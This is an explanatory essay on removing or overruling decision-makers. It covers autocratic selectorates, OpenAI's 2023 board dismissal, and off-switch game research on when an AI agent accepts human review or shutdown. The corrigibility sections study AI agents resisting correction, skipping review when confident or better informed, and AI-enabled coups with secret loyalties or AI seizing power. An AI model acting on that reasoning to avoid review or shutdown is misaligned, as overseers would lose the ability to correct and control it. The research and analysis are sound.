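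Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results don't show whether the models are more or less aggressive than people. Neither study tested how a leader would use a model's advice. The military could test this by running exercises with an unannounced false alarm and comparing how often teams of officers recommend a launch with and without AI assessments.

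## Keeping the ability to overrule or remove the decision-maker

Even if the method of selection is perfect, there must be a way to correct or replace the person selected, because she and her circumstances can change. Suppose the relief minister was informed, able and well-meaning when the president appointed her. Ten years later, her officers know her opinions and shape their reports to match. Merchants now trade grain differently, so much of her experience is out of date, and she has become friends with the owners of the largest mills. If each of the three assumptions has a 5% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all three still hold is 46% after five years and 21% after ten.

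A minister whom nobody can remove also has less reason to keep the assumptions true. She can stop visiting the districts, and she loses nothing by punishing officers who bring bad news. Gilli and Li (2021) cite evidence that long-serving dictators find it increasingly hard to carry out sound economic policies. They suggest this is partly because of what the people around a dictator know about him.

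The president can overrule individual decisions or dismiss the minister. Overruling can prevent a particular harm, but Dessein found that the threat of a veto makes an agent's proposals less informative. A president who relies on dismissal leaves each decision to the minister and judges her on her record, so dismissal usually comes after some harm has occurred. Limits set in advance have to contain the damage until then.

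### Autocracies that replace their leaders

Some countries without free elections have grown quickly, while others have been ruined. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) attributes part of the difference to the selectorate, the group of insiders who can depose the leader, such as army officers or a party's top committee. That power is not enough, because the insiders may be afraid to use it.

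In their model, a bad leader can enrich himself by choosing a policy that harms everyone else. The selectorate then decides whether to replace him. A new leader might be better, but removing the old one might also let a rival group take over. The selectorate removes him only if

(1 − Γ)τ < πΔ,

where Γ is the chance that the group keeps power after removing its leader, τ is what the group gains from holding power, π is the chance that a new leader is good, and Δ is the value of a good policy. Suppose power is worth 20 to the group, a good policy is worth 10, and 30% of possible successors are good. The group will then remove a bad leader only if its risk of losing power is below 15%. A leader who knows that the risk is lower has a reason to govern well. If it is higher, he can govern badly and stay.

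Leaders can weaken this check by repressing the selectorate or bribing it, and a small group costs less to bribe. Besley and Kudamatsu also find that harsh punishment for deposed leaders can backfire. It gives a leader more reason to govern well if he can't stay in office through force or bribery, but if he can, it gives him more reason to use them. An appointing body might therefore do better to offer a failing minister a comfortable retirement.

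To test the theory, Besley and Kudamatsu identified 35 autocracies whose growth was in the top fifth of all regimes lasting at least five years. These successful autocracies had a 13% chance of changing leader in any year, compared with 7% for other autocracies and 26% for democracies. Besley and Kudamatsu found no such link for success in health or education, possibly because insiders can pay for their own doctors and schools.

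They also looked at what happened when leaders died or fell ill, which shows whether the group around a leader could hold power without him. When a stroke incapacitated Portugal's António Salazar in 1968, the president, a retired admiral, named a successor within ten days and the regime continued. Portugal's economy had grown by almost 6% a year. In Guinea, income per head had shrunk under Ahmed Sékou Touré. Army officers overthrew the ruling party about a week after he died in 1984, so his colleagues had probably been right to think they needed him.

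Several cases fit the theory less well. Besley and Kudamatsu found no group that could have disciplined Francisco Franco in Spain or Park Chung Hee in South Korea, though both countries grew fast. The fastest-growing autocracy on their list is Equatorial Guinea from 1996, where one man had ruled since 1979 and companies had recently found oil. They tested for the influence of oil using changes in its price, which would miss the effect of a new discovery.

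It is also uncertain whether changing leaders produces growth or growth makes a ruling group secure enough to change its leader. Besley and Kudamatsu claim only a correlation. A selectorate serves its own members first. China's Politburo eased out Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, apparently because it disliked his attempt to continue Mao's policies, but people outside the party had no say in who replaced him.

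Later studies support the broader idea that rule by one unconstrained person is riskier for growth than rule through a party or an army. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared eight sets of growth figures, eight ways of classifying autocracies and six measures of how far power rests with one person. Where autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the slower growth was mainly in the personal regimes. Autocracies with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. However, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, whether personal regimes show slower growth at all depends on how personal rule is measured. *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, whose data go back to 1789, also finds faster growth under single parties than under personal rulers or monarchs.

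A selectorate can lose its power while its members still hold their offices. In Romania, senior communists chose Nicolae Ceaușescu as leader in 1965, but by the 1980s none of them could stop his disastrous economic policies. According to Egorov and Sonin (2024), China's government has gradually removed the restrictions on its top leader's power. China, which Besley and Kudamatsu used as a leading example, may therefore no longer be one.

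### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 the board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave few details and had no permanent successor ready, and the company had two interim chief executives within three days.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

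The board had formal authority, but the staff and Microsoft had real authority, because the company was worth little without them. Many employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, which Altman's departure put at risk. In Besley and Kudamatsu's terms, the people whose support mattered stood to lose a lot by removing him.

The board may have been wrong to dismiss Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. If the dismissal was a mistake, the staff corrected it. Either way, the directors had the power to dismiss him but could not enforce their decision when nearly everyone who worked for them opposed it.

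The board may also have lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information about the company will find it hard to judge him, and even harder to explain dismissing him to people who see him every day.

OpenAI adopted its current structure in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's. The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. But when the structure took effect, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board. The legal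 power to remove Altman is clear, but it is unclear whether the staff and investors would accept its use.

An appointing body can check before a crisis whether it could remove the decision-maker. For the relief ministry, it should ask who would run the ministry the day after a dismissal, which officials would resign, and who would lose money. It should also have its own source of information about the minister's work, so that it can explain its reasons for a dismissal.

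### When an AI has a reason to accept correction

Even without a salary or a love of power, an AI agent with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it usually can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would still let a person control its off switch. In the paper's model, the AI can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or tell a person its plan and wait for them to either let it proceed or switch it off.

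The AI's goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it thinks its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. A person who never makes mistakes would allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The AI prefers to wait because being switched off would mean the plan was bad.

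Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e in either case. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e,

which is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. The table shows how the limit changes with the AI's confidence.

| Chance the plan is bad, according to the AI | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The AI waits if the person's error rate is below |
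|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

An AI that is certain of its plan gains nothing by waiting for a reviewer's approval, even if the reviewer is perfect, and does worse by waiting if the reviewer might wrongly reject the plan. Acting without approval can be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which should not let the child switch it off.

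An AI that is wrongly confident may act when it should wait for a person to approve or block its plan. Suppose a good plan is worth 10, a bad one −20 and a blocked one 0. The true chance that the plan is bad is 10%, but the AI estimates it at 1%, and the person misjudges plans 10% of the time. The AI calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so it acts. With the true probability, acting is worth 7 and waiting 7.9. Designers can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything, because an AI that is too unsure of what people want does little useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss of usefulness grows when the AI has more options to choose from.

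Whether the AI waits for review also depends on the kind of mistakes the reviewer makes. With a 10% chance of a bad plan, a strict reviewer who stops every bad plan and a quarter of the good ones makes waiting worth 6.75, so the AI acts alone. A lax reviewer who allows every good plan and half of the bad ones makes waiting worth 8, so the AI waits. Such an AI may therefore be more willing to accept the reviewer who offers less protection. A ministry that wants its agent to accept review should try to reduce how often reviewers reject good plans, as well as how often they approve bad ones.

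*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. But according to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Ryan Carey showed that an AI with mistaken assumptions about people's values or rationality can still resist correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that, in their model, the AI can learn about the goal only from the person's choice. An AI that could learn the same thing elsewhere would have less reason to wait for that choice.

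The game's largest assumption is that the AI wants what the person wants. An assessor usually can't be sure of that, and this doubt is the main reason for wanting an off switch. The game shows that uncertainty about what the person wants can make a well-meaning agent accept correction, but an agent that has a different goal and is sure of it would not have that reason to accept correction.

Some researchers have therefore tried to make accepting correction a goal in itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a small set of separate goals, one of which penalises any first move that permanently removes future options. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask, and it learns to ask because of the rewards it receives rather than because it is unsure what people want. Both approaches depend on developers specifying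 the rewards well, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest is hard.

### When the AI knows something the reviewer doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the AI knows, but a minister reviewing an AI agent's purchases doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person lacks some of the AI's information, the AI may have a reason to avoid review even if it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational.

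In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that suits only one of the two systems, with each equally likely, and only the AI knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
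| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a user with the old system says no, because saying yes would lose her 1 on average. A user with the new system says yes and gains 2 on average, so the average over both users is 1. The user and the AI do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one, while new code runs only on the new system, where it gains 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. No other arrangement does as well, so the AI's best choice is to skip review half the time.

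One remedy is to have the AI tell the user which code it has. She would then run it only when it suited her system, for an average of 2, and the AI could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the AI can communicate everything it has observed. But they also prove that the AI may ask less often if communication improves only partially, or if the person gets more information of her own. In one of their constructions, allowing the AI a single extra message changes it from always asking to almost never asking.

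Garber and colleagues argue that skipping review may do harm even though the AI and the user have the same goal here, because the numbers may not include everything the user cares about. A procurement agent might correctly calculate that asking about small contracts wastes money, but the ministry might also want officials to know where its grain comes from. The paper's model also covers only one decision and assumes that asking takes no time or money. It is unclear how often real tasks resemble its examples.

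The result gives the ministry a reason to make the agent show the reviewer all the evidence behind a purchase, rather than a slightly longer summary. If that would be too much to read, the ministry should decide which purchases need review instead of leaving that to the agent.

### Subordinates who can refuse

Leaders also depend on people to carry out their orders. In 1973, Thailand's military refused to suppress student demonstrations against the prime minister, Thanom Kittikachorn, who then fled the country. Such refusals are an unreliable check, since the Chinese army obeyed orders to crush the protests in Beijing in 1989. Subordinates may also refuse good orders, or obstruct them as Punjab's accountants did. But a leader who knows that his staff might refuse an order has to consider that before giving it.

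Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants. If AI systems did that work and obeyed one leader, that leader would no longer need those people's consent. They think heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI companies are most likely to attempt a coup with such systems, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They also warn that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.

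A smaller abuse of power works the same way. Suppose the minister orders her staff to withhold grain from opposition districts before an election, and ten dispatchers must each sign the order. If each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 89%. Any of them could also tell a newspaper. If ten copies of one AI model replace them, and the copies all respond alike with the same 20% chance of refusing, the chance of any refusal falls to 20%. If the developer has trained the model to obey every order, it falls to zero.

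The argument concerns systems more capable than those now in use. AI staff also need not be obedient, since developers can train them to refuse orders, and some try to. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to behave, Anthropic asks them to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as soldiers or officials might refuse. An assessor has to test whether a model does so under pressure.

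A reader's reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that someone who seized power with AI would have to trust the AI systems, and could not easily use people to control them. If the systems' goals differed from his, they could take power for themselves. This might deter a cautious leader, but a reckless one would put everyone else at greater risk.

AI staff can be trained to refuse orders and still accept correction, if refusal means only declining to act. An AI that won't withhold the grain can still let officials switch it off, just as a dispatcher who won't sign an order can still accept dismissal. The ministry would lose both protections if the AI used its disagreement as a reason to resist being replaced. A model may also wrongly refuse a lawful order in an emergency, so people need a quick way to take over the task.

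Davidson and colleagues propose that developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties so that no small group has exclusive use of them. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Buying from several providers helps in the dispatchers' case only if the models differ in what they refuse. A ministry can test this by giving the models the same improper orders in a simulation.

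All these safeguards are weaker if the ministry can't work without the AI. Suppose no official remembers how to buy grain, so switching off the purchasing agent would stop deliveries for a month. The minister would then tolerate a lot of misconduct before switching it off, much as Guinea's party bureau tolerated Sékou Touré. The ministry can avoid this by keeping a few trained buyers and letting them run purchases for one week each season with the agent turned off.
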